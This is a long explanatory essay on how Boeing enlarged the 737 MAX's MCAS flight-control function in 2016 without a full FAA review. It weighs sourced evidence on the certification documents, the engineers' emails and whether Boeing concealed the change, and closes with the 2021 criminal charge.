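# The MCAS redesign on the Boeing 737 MAX: a safety-critical change without full regulatory review

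## The aircraft, the software function and how the FAA approves designs

The Boeing 737 MAX is a single-aisle airliner, the fourth generation of a design that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first approved in 1967. The FAA approved the first MAX model on March 8, 2017, and it entered passenger service that May, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The MAX's flight-control software included a function new to the 737, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without pilot action. In March 2016, during the approval process, Boeing extended MCAS to low-speed flight and roughly quadrupled how far it could move the tail. The FAA never reassessed the function as a whole. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019,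 after MCAS responded to false sensor readings, killing all 346 people on board.

### Why the aircraft needed MCAS

Two surfaces at the tail control whether an airliner's nose points up or down. The larger is the stabilizer. On the 737, an electric motor slowly tilts the whole stabilizer to set the aircraft's balance, or "trim". The elevator is a smaller hinged panel along the stabilizer's rear edge that moves when a pilot pushes or pulls the control column. In ordinary flying, a pilot raises or lowers the nose with the elevator, then adjusts the stabilizer with switches on the control wheel until the column needs no force to hold. But the stabilizer is more powerful than the elevator. If it tilts far enough in the nose-down direction, a pilot cannot hold the nose up even by pulling the column all the way back.

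The other quantity that matters is the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. It grows when a pilot pulls up hard or lets the aircraft get slow, and past a critical value the wing stalls, meaning it abruptly loses lift. The 737 has two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the fuselage, each a small vane that lines up with the airflow like a weathervane.

The MAX's engines were larger than those of its predecessor, the 737 Next Generation (NG), so Boeing mounted them higher and farther forward. At high angles of attack, the engine housings produce some lift ahead of the aircraft's center of gravity, which tips the nose up. The FAA (2020), in its review of the aircraft's return to service, described the result as a problem of feel, because the control column became lighter than the regulations allow close to a stall and in hard turns. The regulations require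 a firm pull in those conditions so that a pilot cannot drift into a stall without noticing. Airline crews almost never fly in those conditions, but the FAA could not certify the aircraft until Boeing had dealt with the problem.

Boeing used software to produce the heavier control feel that the rules required. The 737 NG already had a Speed Trim System, which moved the stabilizer automatically while a pilot flew by hand, and Boeing added MCAS to that system. When the angle of attack rose too high, MCAS tilted the stabilizer slightly nose-down, so the pilot had to pull harder to keep the nose where it was.

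(It is not entirely settled that feel was all MCAS provided. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), could not rule out that MCAS and related functions also worked as a stall protection system. This was a panel of specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, which the FAA convened after the crashes. The distinction has consequences, because FAA guidance does not accept a stall system that a single failure can set off by accident.)

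### From a sensor reading to a nose-down command

MCAS could operate only when a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted. The version that the FAA originally certified used the reading from one angle-of-attack sensor, although the aircraft had two. Once that reading passed a threshold, which varied with airspeed, the flight control computer moved the stabilizer nose-down at 0.27 degrees per second. The size of the movement depended on the speed and the angle of attack. Control surfaces produce more force at higher airspeeds, so a small movement at high speed has the same effect as a large one at low speed. The largest single command, at low speed, was 2.5 degrees (a figure from the 2016 change), which took a little over nine seconds. When the angle of attack fell again, MCAS moved the stabilizer back.

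MCAS worked as intended when the sensor reading was correct. But if the sensor was stuck at a high value during a normal climb, MCAS pushed the nose down, because the software did not compare the two vanes. A pilot could interrupt it with the trim switches on the control wheel, but releasing the switch also reset the function, and if the false reading persisted, MCAS issued a new command five seconds later. Each command moved the stabilizer by a set amount from its current position, and Boeing had put no limit on the total. Unless the pilot fully reversed each command, the stabilizer moved further in the nose-down direction with each cycle, until the elevator could no longer compensate.

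Pilots could stop MCAS by using two cutout switches between their seats to disconnect the electric trim. They then had to move the stabilizer by turning a wheel by hand. The Joint Authorities Technical Review pointed out that this takes more force the faster the aircraft is flying and the further it is out of trim.

### The two crashes

Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta on October 29, 2018, and crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes later, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesian investigators found that a repairer had miscalibrated the aircraft's replacement angle-of-attack sensor, and that nobody had caught the error. The FAA and Boeing matched stabilizer movements on the flight recorder to repeated activation of MCAS. The aircraft had behaved the same way on its previous flight, when the crew used the cutout switches and landed safely at their destination. The FAA took this as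 evidence that an average crew with no warning could handle the problem using existing procedures. On November 7 it ordered a revised procedure for a runaway stabilizer, told Boeing to address the software, and let the aircraft keep flying.

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa on March 10, 2019, killing all 157 people on board. Satellite tracking data resembled the Lion Air recording, and wreckage showed that the aircraft had been configured in a way that armed MCAS. The FAA grounded the MAX on March 13. Its later review found that erroneous data from a single sensor triggered MCAS in both accidents and, combined with the reset logic, produced repeated nose-down commands. The grounding lasted until November 18, 2020, according to the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020). By then Boeing had rewritten MCAS to use both sensors, to act only once each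 time the angle of attack rose too high, and to stop while pilots could still control the nose with the elevator.

### How the FAA approves a design

The FAA approves an aircraft design by issuing a type certificate. Factories and individual aircraft need separate approvals. The manufacturer must show that the design meets the rules, and the FAA must find that it does. The *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020), a review of the FAA's aircraft certification process, says that certifying a design usually takes five to eight years. Certifying the MAX took about five years.

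According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, Boeing applied on June 30, 2012 for an amended type certificate, the FAA's approval of a new version of an already approved design. A manufacturer can take this route unless the changes are so extensive that the FAA would have to examine nearly the whole aircraft again. The certification work then covers only the changes and whatever they affect.

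Next the FAA sets the standards that the design must meet. Safety rules tighten over the decades, and a new aircraft must meet the current ones. Under the Changed Product Rule (14 CFR 21.101), a modified aircraft must also meet the current rules unless the FAA finds that a change is not significant, that it does not affect the part in question, or that meeting the newer rule would be impractical or add little to safety. In those cases, the aircraft may meet an older version of the rule. The MAX was approved under a mixture of standards dating from 1967 to 2012.

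The manufacturer then writes certification plans. Each plan covers one part of the design and states which tests and analyses the manufacturer will use to show that it meets the rules, and who will approve the evidence. The MAX had 93 plans. The FAA opens an issue paper if a feature needs special analysis or if the FAA and the manufacturer need to agree on how to show compliance. Every issue paper must be closed before the FAA can certify the design.

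The safety analysis has two parts. In the hazard assessment, engineers list the ways each function can fail and rate how bad each failure would be. In the system safety assessment, they use the design and its components' failure rates to argue that each failure is rare enough for its severity rating. FAA pilots later fly the aircraft to judge its handling and check the manufacturer's data. A final board confirms that every item in the plans is complete, and the FAA issues the certificate.

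That order of work is harder to follow when the design changes, as designs do over five years. Boeing expanded MCAS a year before the FAA certified the aircraft, when the project already had its plans and early assessments. The larger MCAS would therefore be reassessed only if somebody reopened those plans and assessments.

### The hazard ratings

The ratings form a ladder, and on the scale that the industry generally uses, each step up cuts the permitted failure rate a hundredfold.

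| Rating | Effect of the failure | Highest acceptable rate |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 flight hours |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins or a significant increase in workload | 1 in 100,000 flight hours |
| Hazardous | Crew so overloaded that they may not perform reliably; serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million flight hours |
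| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion flight hours |

A low calculated probability of failure is not enough when the outcome would be catastrophic. Under the fail-safe principle in FAA guidance, designers must assume that any single component can fail, however reliable it is, and no such failure may prevent a safe landing. A function that relies on one sensor can therefore be acceptable under a lower hazard rating but unacceptable under the catastrophic rating.

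One function can have several ratings. Boeing classed the loss of MCAS, where it fails to act when needed, as minor. It classed an unwanted activation in the outer part of the flight envelope (the range of speeds and maneuvers the aircraft can fly) as hazardous, so it had to show a rate below 1 in 10 million. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing's calculation included a 1-in-1,000 chance of the aircraft being in that part of the envelope, so the failure itself only had to be rarer than about 1 in 10,000. The panel objected that this was not standard practice, since the 1-in-1,000 figure was meant for choosing which handling tests to fly.

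Ratings also depend on what engineers expect the pilots to do. FAA guidance for test flights often allows one second for a pilot to recognize a malfunction and three more to respond. In those four seconds, MCAS, moving the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, would shift it slightly over one degree, which Boeing assumed a pilot could readily overcome. The panel looked for studies supporting those times and found none. It also noted that a test pilot who knows which failure is coming is in a very different position from an airline pilot who does not.

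### Delegated certification

The FAA delegates some of these findings. Under 49 U.S.C. 44702(d), it may delegate to a qualified private person the examination, testing and inspection needed to issue a certificate. Federal aviation agencies relied on private individuals for such work in the 1920s, before the FAA existed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (2021). The current arrangement, Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), dates from 2005 and lets a company run a unit that acts for the FAA. In Boeing's unit, employees called authorized representatives could find, on the FAA's behalf, that part of the design met the rules. Such representatives are legally independent of Boeing while doing that work, though Boeing pays their salaries. The FAA can withdraw a delegation at any time and reverse a delegated decision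 that it considers unreasonable. It defends the system as a way to save its own engineers for safety-critical and novel matters. The agency must be able to identify those matters, but at the start of a project it relies heavily on the manufacturer's own description of the design to decide which work to keep. The FAA's Boeing Aviation Safety Oversight Office in the Seattle area supervised Boeing and reviewed the work the agency had kept, with a far smaller staff than the Boeing unit it oversaw.

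### Four explanations

The FAA had a procedure for rating hazards, the authority to make the important findings itself, and about a year between when MCAS was enlarged and when the aircraft was certified. There are four competing explanations for why the change still did not get a full review, and more than one could be partly right.

There are four possible explanations for why the FAA did not stop the MCAS redesign. The most damning for Boeing is that the company concealed the change from the FAA. A second is that concealment made no difference, because the rules did not require a new review of a change like this one. Others argue that by 2016 the decision about what needed another review had been delegated to Boeing's side, and the FAA was no longer part of it. A fourth is that a review would have accepted the design anyway, since FAA engineers would have started from the same assumptions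 about how quickly pilots respond.

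## What changed in 2016 and which documents were not updated

The four explanations disagree about why the MCAS redesign escaped a full review, but there is little dispute about what Boeing did in 2016, because its emails, minutes and design documents establish most of the dates and numbers. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure obtained an estimated 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others. Readers can check some of them in the committee's *The Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the record of an October 2019 hearing, which reprints two versions of Boeing's requirements for MCAS and some slides on the aircraft's stall behavior. For most of the emails, though, readers depend on what the committee chose to quote. Democratic staff wrote the committee's final report, which is harshly critical of Boeing and sometimes draws conclusions that go further than the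 documents support.

### MCAS before the redesign

Boeing designed the original MCAS for the wind-up turn, a maneuver in which a test pilot flies fast and keeps tightening the turn, raising the angle of attack and the G-force (the load on the aircraft, which is 1g in steady, level flight). The control column felt too light in these turns. Boeing's engineers first considered vortex generators, small metal vanes on the wing, but these did not solve the problem, so the company turned to software. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that high-speed handling was the main reason for the original MCAS.

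That version acted only when the angle of attack and the G-force both exceeded set values, and it could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. The G-force condition matters a good deal in hindsight. A vane stuck at a high value could satisfy the angle-of-attack condition, but an airliner in a normal climb stays close to 1g, so a bad vane alone should not have set MCAS off. (This is a deduction from the design parameters. The committee took the G-force condition from reporting by the New York Times, whereas the 0.6-degree limit appears in a Boeing document from July 2015.)

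### The redesign of March 30, 2016

Flight tests then showed that the MAX handled poorly as it approached a stall at lower speeds. The older Speed Trim System could not correct this by itself, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review. Engineers had already identified a possible tendency to pitch up near the stall before MCAS existed.

On March 30, 2016, senior leaders of the MAX program met at Boeing's site in Everett, Washington, for a presentation titled "737 MAX / Stall Characteristics – Mitigation". Two days later, a manager in the stability and control group reported by email that the leaders had approved a flight-control configuration for the basic stall problem. They had also approved "an update to the MCAS control law" for what the manager called a special case, stalls at high altitude with the flaps retracted. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure names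 the executives who approved the redesign as Keith Leverkuhn, the program's general manager, and Michael Teal, its chief project engineer.

In 2020, four years after the redesign, Teal told committee staff that he had not known that MCAS relied on one sensor or that it could activate repeatedly. If his account is right, one of the two people who approved the change did not know about the features that made it dangerous, both of which the redesign left unchanged.

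| Feature | Before the redesign | After the redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Speed range | High speed | High and low speed |
| Triggers | High angle of attack together with high G-force | High angle of attack, including at 1g |
| Authority (largest single command) | 0.6 degrees | 2.5 degrees |
| Sensor input | One angle-of-attack sensor at a time, alternating between flights | No change |
| Repeated activation | Possible | No change |

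Boeing had to drop the G-force condition for MCAS's new low-speed task, because an aircraft can approach a stall slowly at 1g. The task also required more stabilizer movement. Both changes make sense if the angle-of-attack sensor is working. But without the G-force condition, one false reading was enough to start MCAS in ordinary flight, and MCAS could now move the stabilizer much further than before.

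The new limit of 2.5 degrees was about 4.2 times the old limit of 0.6 degrees. At 0.27 degrees per second, a full command lasted about 9.3 seconds. At the same rate, the original version would have reached its limit after 2.2 seconds.

This made the pilot's speed of response far more important. Under the old limit, MCAS would have finished moving the stabilizer within the four seconds Boeing allowed for a response, so a slow pilot would have faced the same 0.6 degrees of movement as a quick one. After the redesign, the stabilizer moved nearly twice the old maximum in those four seconds and kept moving for another five if the pilot did nothing.

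MCAS could still activate repeatedly, as it could before the redesign, but the larger commands made repetition more serious. Two full commands with no correction in between could now move the stabilizer 5 degrees, if it had that much travel left. The original version would have needed more than eight commands to move it that far. After the Lion Air crash, Indonesian investigators tested this in a simulator and found that the control column became too heavy to move after two uncorrected activations.

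The FAA's return-to-service review listed MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, its repeated commands and its trim authority as separate safety issues, of which only the trim authority dates from 2016.

Boeing described the enlarged function to airlines only after the first crash. A pilots' forum thread, *Indonesian aircraft missing off Jakarta*, contains what appears to be a copy of Boeing's November 2018 message. The message lists steep turns and flight near the stall as the two uses of MCAS and gives the 2.5-degree limit.

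### The documents that Boeing revised and those it left alone

Boeing's engineers kept the requirements for MCAS in an internal document called a coordination sheet. The July 2015 version lists the 0.6-degree limit. The next version that the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure cites for the limit lists 2.5 degrees and is dated March 30, 2016, so the engineers updated their own record on the day of the approval. They issued another version that July and two more after the FAA had certified the aircraft. But these were working papers, and Boeing told the committee it could find no record of sharing any of them with the FAA.

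The certification plans were the more formal way to tell the FAA about a change to MCAS. When committee staff asked Teal whose job it was to tell the agency, he answered that "the certification plans would have to be updated". The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had updated neither the plans nor the preliminary system safety assessment to cover low-speed operation. The preliminary assessment is an early version of the safety argument, which engineers write while the design can still change.

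The plans also omitted the new purpose of MCAS, which was to help the aircraft meet the rules on stalls. A reader with the old plan would have thought of MCAS as a fix for hard turns at high speed and had no reason to ask how it behaved or might fail near a stall.

Revising a certification plan was not unusual. The hearing record of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure includes pages from one that had reached Revision O. But MCAS fell under two plans, one for the stabilizer and one for the flight control computer, so a complete update would probably have meant changing both.

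Boeing continued to revise its safety documents after March 2016. It sent the FAA a new revision of the stabilizer safety assessment in November 2016 and one for the flight control computer in January 2017, and the FAA delegated approval of both to Boeing's unit. The Joint Authorities Technical Review accordingly found that Boeing had not "consistently updated" the system safety assessment and the hazard assessment, a weaker finding than the one on the certification plans.

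The panel also complained that none of these documents treated MCAS as a whole. Many were revisions of 737 NG documents, and the description of MCAS was scattered among them. In the panel's view, Boeing used its hazard assessments to record a design it had already settled on, when they should have helped shape it.

The FAA's *stablizer trim system* (2022), a public copy of a Boeing safety analysis, illustrates how much such an analysis depends on an accurate description of the system. Boeing's engineers start with the changes to the trim system and use fault trees (diagrams of how failures combine) to look for dangerous combinations. They conclude that after any single failure the aircraft can continue to a safe landing "without requiring exceptional pilot skill or strength". To reach that conclusion, an analyst must know how far the stabilizer might move by mistake. A pilot might easily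 hold the nose up against a runaway that stops at 0.6 degrees but struggle against one that continues to 2.5 degrees.

At least one compliance test did not account for MCAS. The rules require the aircraft to remain controllable when it is out of trim, and they define the test condition as three seconds of trim movement. Boeing used the ordinary electric trim rate of 0.2 degrees per second, which gives 0.6 degrees. (This equals the old MCAS limit, apparently by coincidence.) Three seconds at the MCAS rate would have given 0.81 degrees, and a full MCAS command was 2.5 degrees, more than four times what Boeing tested. The rule did not require a test at 2.5 degrees, but the Joint Authorities Technical Review doubted that a fixed three seconds was suitable for a system that moves the stabilizer by itself.

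The accounts of the hazard assessment do not quite match. An article in The Columbian reports from the inspector general's timeline that Boeing revised the assessment in 2016, after the redesign, and did not submit the revised documents to the FAA. According to the article, the revision concluded that a false activation would be catastrophic if the pilot took more than ten seconds to respond. (The timeline itself, by the Department of Transportation OIG (2020), is a factual history and makes no recommendations.)

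But the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found the same conclusion in the July 2015 coordination sheet and traced it to an email about simulator tests from November 2012. The wording hardly changed between 2015 and 2018, even though MCAS became four times as powerful. According to that passage, the pilots had tried the failure only in wind-up turns, the maneuver for which Boeing had designed the original MCAS. Boeing may have reconsidered the question in 2016 and reached the same answer, but it seems more likely that somebody carried the old text forward, although the wording alone cannot prove it.

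| Document | What Boeing did after the redesign |
|---|---|
| MCAS coordination sheet (internal) | Revised it on March 30, 2016, and again on July 5 |
| Certification plans | Did not update them for low-speed operation or the stall rules |
| Preliminary system safety assessment | Did not update it for low-speed operation or the stall rules |
| Hazard assessment | Revised it internally, but not consistently, and did not submit the revised documents |
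| System safety assessments | Submitted new revisions, but did not update them consistently for MCAS |
| Flight crew operations manual | Asked the FAA on March 30, 2016, to let it remove MCAS |

A Boeing pilot asked the FAA to change the manual about three hours after the leadership meeting. The FAA official who agreed to the request did not know about the redesign, and the committee could not determine whether the pilot did.

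After the Lion Air crash, FAA staff re-examined the certification documents. They wrote in a draft report that Boeing's revisions for MCAS were hard to trace and poorly explained, and that an independent reviewer could not have understood the full system from the safety assessment alone.

This evidence shows that the documents were incomplete, but not why. Boeing did plan to show the redesigned MCAS to the FAA's pilots. Slides from the March 30 meeting include an "FAA Communication Plan", under which Boeing and FAA pilots would try the new software in a simulator around June 13 and in the air around July 11. But the engineers who reviewed safety assessments worked from documents, so those still needed updating even if pilots saw a demonstration.

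### The June 2016 test flight and the review that followed

On June 13, 2016, MCAS repeatedly undid a Boeing test pilot's trim inputs during a low-speed maneuver. An engineer who studied the flight data wrote that the "ratchiness" of MCAS was making the aircraft oscillate, and recommended a formal problem report, known at Boeing as a squawk. One of the test pilots filed it. The engineer, who was an authorized representative, had asked colleagues in December 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single angle-of-attack sensor.

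The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure quotes emails from the following week about a failure much like those in the later accidents. On June 15 an engineer asked what would happen if the angle-of-attack or speed data were faulty. A colleague replied that MCAS "shuts down immediately". This may have been true if the computer could detect that the signal was invalid, but it was not true of a plausible false reading from the one sensor in use.

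Another engineer asked on June 16 whether the trim problem was a safety or a certification issue. The June 20 answer was that it was probably not a safety issue, except that a pilot could "fight the MCAS input" and over time end up badly out of trim.

According to the minutes of a Boeing review meeting on June 22, MCAS had prevented the pilot from trimming at a speed 13 percent above the stall. The participants decided to raise the angle of attack at which MCAS would start, so that it would stay inactive at that speed. They called this an "easy fix" and saw "no real requirement violation", though the change would reduce the pilots' workload during certification demonstrations.

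They also discussed what a falsely high reading would do and concluded that other systems would be reacting to the same fault, that MCAS was "small in comparison", and that no redesign was needed. The email with the minutes ends: "All changes are minimal / low collateral damage, therefore no additional flight testing."

In that sentence, "all changes" refers to the changes from the June meeting, chiefly the higher threshold, and not to the whole March redesign. Pilots were still due to fly the redesigned MCAS in July. Boeing's flight test certification report, which the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reprints in part in its hearing record, later found that the aircraft's stall behavior met the rules. This is good evidence that the aircraft handled acceptably in the stalls the pilots flew, but little evidence of what MCAS would do with a bad sensor.

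The June meeting is nonetheless a clear example of change classification, the decision whether a change is small enough to proceed under the existing approval or needs a new review. "Minimal" was a reasonable label for the threshold change itself, since a higher threshold makes MCAS activate less often, although it doesn't prevent activation when a vane is stuck well above the threshold. But the participants treated a much larger question in the same meeting just as lightly.

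The comparison of MCAS with other systems is hard to defend. One of those systems was the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. It can startle and distract a crew, but it does not move the stabilizer. The phrase "small in comparison" would have been easier to accept when MCAS could move the stabilizer by only 0.6 degrees. The published minutes contain no calculation of how far MCAS could push the nose down, and no test of a false reading.

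The minutes also contain nothing about the larger change behind the problem. The engineers judged the new threshold against the June version of MCAS, which already had the larger authority. Comparing each change only with the previous version can make a series of changes look harmless. If the engineers had used the version in the certification plans, they would also have had to count the new speed range, the missing G-force condition and the fourfold increase in authority.

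The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure treats the June emails as evidence that Boeing dismissed warnings of the crashes. This is partly fair, because on June 13, as in the crashes, MCAS kept acting after the pilot had trimmed against it. But MCAS was responding to a false reading in the crashes, which happened as the aircraft were climbing away from an airport, and nothing in the emails suggests that a sensor failed on June 13. The aircraft was flying slowly that day, and MCAS was responding to a high angle of attack.

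The emails show that, within about a week, Boeing's engineers discussed both a false reading and a pilot struggling against repeated commands, but the emails do not show that anybody foresaw the accidents. Boeing later told the committee that its experts and pilots had considered repeated activation caused by a faulty sensor and had decided that a crew could manage it with well-understood techniques.

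In December 2018, after the first crash, Boeing gave the FAA a presentation on how it had developed MCAS. According to the slides, engineers and test pilots had discussed repeated false activation and judged it no worse than a single one. That judgment is correct only if the pilot fully reverses each command before the next begins. The slides cite an email summarizing the meeting of June 22, 2016 as the source of the judgment, which was "not documented in formal certification" records.

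## The view that Boeing concealed the change

Some critics think Boeing left the redesign out of its safety documents because it wanted the FAA to pay little attention to MCAS. Democratic staff on the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure argued that the company had played MCAS down since 2013, because anything that looked new could lead to more scrutiny and more pilot training. Federal prosecutors made a narrower accusation in January 2021, when they charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States and alleged that two of its employees had intentionally misled the FAA about the changes to MCAS. In both accusations, the alleged motive was to keep pilot training cheap.

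### The promise of no simulator training

When pilots move to a new version of an aircraft they already fly, the FAA decides how much extra training they need, on a scale from Level A to Level E. At Level A, reading a bulletin or some highlighted manual pages can be enough. Level B adds instruction such as a lecture or computer course, with a short test. Level E requires training in a full flight simulator or the aircraft itself. Boeing wanted 737 NG pilots to need no more than Level B training for the MAX.

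Simulator sessions are expensive for airlines. According to The Columbian, Southwest Airlines, a key early customer, insisted that its pilots, who already flew older 737s, should not need any. Boeing had agreed to cut the price of each Southwest MAX by $1 million if the FAA required simulator training.

Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, told staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that Level B training was "a design objective". On May 4, 2013, he emailed senior colleagues a list of 14 open design questions and risks, one of which was keeping the training to 16 hours or less at Level B. One of his concerns was an autopilot change that MCAS had made necessary. He was worried about this side effect, not about whether pilots could handle MCAS itself, but the email shows that the program's leaders were already checking new features against the training target.

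A training target is normal for a new version of an old aircraft. Boeing's target gave it a motive to conceal the change, but does not show that anyone acted on that motive.

### The 2013 decision about what to call MCAS

The best evidence that somebody acted on it is an entry from later that month, dated May 21, 2013, in the database Boeing used to track compliance questions. The entry begins with the complaint that "every new buzzword represents a company and airline cost" because manuals and training have to change. It recommends looking into dropping the name MCAS and covering the function under "revised speed trim".

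The employees who met to discuss this chose a compromise. According to a June 7 email summarizing the meeting, they would keep using the name MCAS inside Boeing but describe the function externally as an addition to Speed Trim. They feared that emphasizing MCAS as a new function might mean "greater certification and training impact". They also agreed to make an upcoming presentation to the European regulator consistent with this description.

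The group decided to ask an authorized representative about the plan, and the representative agreed with it. This may be the most troubling detail in the episode, because the representative was supposed to protect the FAA's interests while doing FAA work, and the plan was partly meant to avoid extra FAA scrutiny.

Boeing gave a milder account in a September 2020 letter to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The company wrote that the team had considered dropping the name MCAS but recommended keeping it, and that their manager agreed. That is true, but the committee pointed out that Boeing had left out the other half of the recommendation, about how to describe MCAS to outsiders.

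The description was also technically correct, since MCAS was part of the Speed Trim System. Boeing's engineers also treated the two as one system in the cockpit. They had planned a separate light to warn pilots of an MCAS failure, but deleted it because the existing Speed Trim light would cover the same failure.

The people at the 2013 meeting cannot have decided to hide the redesign, which was nearly three years away, and no senior Boeing officials attended. But Boeing kept using the 2013 description of MCAS after the system had changed, and by April 2016 what had been merely convenient was misleading. The Department of Transportation's inspector general found that Boeing had presented MCAS to the FAA as a modification of Speed Trim that would activate only in limited conditions. As a result, FAA engineers did not single it out for detailed review.

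### The request to change the pilots' manual

Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, dealt with the FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group, which decides what training pilots need. On March 30, 2016, about three hours after the meeting that approved the redesign, he emailed an official there and asked to remove MCAS from the flight crew operations manual and the training material. He wrote that pilots would not notice MCAS working and that it "only operates WAY outside of the normal operating envelope". The official agreed, on the understanding that Boeing had not changed the original design of MCAS.

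Forkner's email fairly described the operating envelope of the original MCAS, but not of the version that Boeing's leaders had approved at a meeting that morning. The email therefore looks like either deception or an honest mistake, depending on whether he had heard about the meeting.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure could not establish whether Forkner had been told about the redesign, and its staff were unable to interview him. Keith Leverkuhn, the program's general manager, said he had not been aware of Forkner's request to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. Teal answered "I don't recall" to four questions about the request. Both men thought somebody should have told Forkner about the redesign, but neither was certain that anybody had.

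The timing of Forkner's request looks suspicious, but it could be a coincidence. Boeing employees had been trying to limit changes to the manuals since 2013, so he had a reason to make the request even if he didn't know about the redesign.

His later conduct is harder to explain. In November 2016, after a session in a MAX simulator, Forkner told a colleague in a chat message that MCAS was now active at low speed, and that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The colleague replied that it wasn't a lie, because nobody had told the two of them. The exchange suggests that Forkner did not know about the redesign in March but knew about the wider speed range by November. His lawyer later said that Forkner had been talking about a simulator that was not working properly. On January 17, 2017, Forkner emailed the FAA again and asked it to remove MCAS from the tables that list the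 differences between the NG and the MAX for pilots.

If Forkner understood in November that he had given the FAA wrong information, he had two months to correct it before he asked for another deletion. The timing is the strongest evidence of deliberate concealment by an individual. But it concerns what one Boeing pilot told the FAA office that set training requirements, and that office did not review safety assessments.

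Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, gave Congress a different reason for leaving MCAS out of the manual, saying that training material should contain what pilots need to fly the aircraft and should not try to teach them system details. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure objected that the 2013 minutes mention cost and scrutiny but not overloading pilots. Both motives could have been real. In January 2019, three months after the Lion Air crash, Boeing was still telling the FAA that its rationale for the omission "remains valid", so at least some people there may have believed it.

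Boeing did tell at least one airline about MCAS. In July 2014, Forkner and a colleague gave Southwest a 75-page presentation on MAX training that included two slides on MCAS. But the slides described the original version, and Southwest's pilots never received the information. The unions at Southwest and American Airlines said that their members learned about MCAS only after the Lion Air crash.

In its final report, the committee was more cautious about Boeing's intent than its Democratic chairman, Peter DeFazio, had been in public. DeFazio spoke of "Boeing's efforts to conceal critical information from regulators", as Courthouse News reported. His staff wrote in the report that it was "difficult to know" whether Boeing had meant to deceive anybody or had simply shown poor judgment when it removed MCAS from the manuals and did not share its simulator results.

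### Boeing's reply

In its September 2020 letter, Boeing wrote that it "did not hide MCAS from the FAA" or from its customers. It said its employees had disclosed the function repeatedly over many years to the FAA, foreign regulators and airlines, calling it MCAS and expressly describing it as a "new" system on the 737 MAX.

Boeing told the committee that it had informed the FAA and international regulators "on numerous occasions" that the final design of MCAS differed from the earlier one and could now also operate at low speeds. FAA personnel had also watched the expanded MCAS operate during certification flight tests.

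The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure accepted that Boeing gave the FAA information about MCAS, sometimes called it new, and mentioned its wider operating range in some communications. This rules out the simplest version of the concealment theory, in which the FAA did not know that MCAS existed or that it had changed.

But Boeing's answer is specific only about speed. An engineer who heard that MCAS now worked at lower speeds might not have realized that it could move the stabilizer four times as far, or that a single bad sensor could now trigger it in ordinary flight. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that FAA technical staff would not have learned from the documents Boeing submitted how MCAS was built, which signals it used or how far it could move the stabilizer.

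Boeing also never submitted to the FAA its analysis of how likely various failures were on the MAX. The Columbian reported that the analysis had found that the failure of an angle-of-attack sensor could be catastrophic. Boeing accepted the risk because it judged the failure extremely remote, and it treated the analysis as an internal document that the FAA had not required. An FAA engineer who read it might well have objected, citing the fail-safe principle.

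As far as the committee could tell, the FAA also never received the simulator finding that a response slower than ten seconds could be catastrophic. But Teal and Leverkuhn told the committee they had not known about it either, and Teal said he learned of it only while preparing for his interview. If they were telling the truth, the program's two leaders could not have decided to hide the result from the FAA, and Boeing's engineers were also failing to get important information to their own management.

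### Who in the FAA knew

The inspector general asked FAA staff what they had known before the aircraft was certified. Their answers, reported by Courthouse News and The Columbian, varied with their jobs.

| FAA staff | Role in the approval | What they knew about the redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Flight-test pilots | Flew the aircraft to judge its handling | Knew about it in the final months of certification |
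| The engineer who reviewed the system safety assessment | Recommended letting Boeing approve the assessment | Said he did not know about the increased authority |
| Other certification engineers | Checked the design against the rules | Said they did not know; several first saw a full picture of MCAS in January 2019 |
| Staff who approved the level of pilot training | Decided what MAX pilots had to learn and what the manual could omit | Said they did not know |

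These statements came after the two crashes, when nobody at the FAA had much reason to admit having known about the change. But the certification engineers' account fits the outdated plans they were working from.

Boeing planned to demonstrate the redesign to the FAA's own flight-test pilots, which is evidence against the view that it set out to hide the change from the whole agency. There is no public evidence of a plan to treat the FAA's offices differently in 2016, though Boeing may have been open with the pilots because it had to be, while keeping quiet with the offices that could order more analysis or training.

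The pilots were also poorly placed to recognize the danger, since they were judging how the aircraft handled with working sensors. Recognizing it required combining what the pilots knew about the larger movements with what the safety engineers were supposed to know about sensor failures, which no one at the FAA did. The inspector general blamed poor communication within the FAA as well as between the FAA and Boeing.

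### The criminal cases

On January 7, 2021, the Justice Department charged Boeing with one count of conspiracy to defraud the United States and filed a deferred prosecution agreement, according to its case page, *United States v. The Boeing Company*. Under such an agreement, prosecutors bring a charge but promise to drop it if the company meets certain conditions. Boeing admitted responsibility for the acts in the charge. It also agreed to pay nearly $250 million in fines and to set up a $500 million fund for the victims' relatives, The Texas Tribune (2023) reported.

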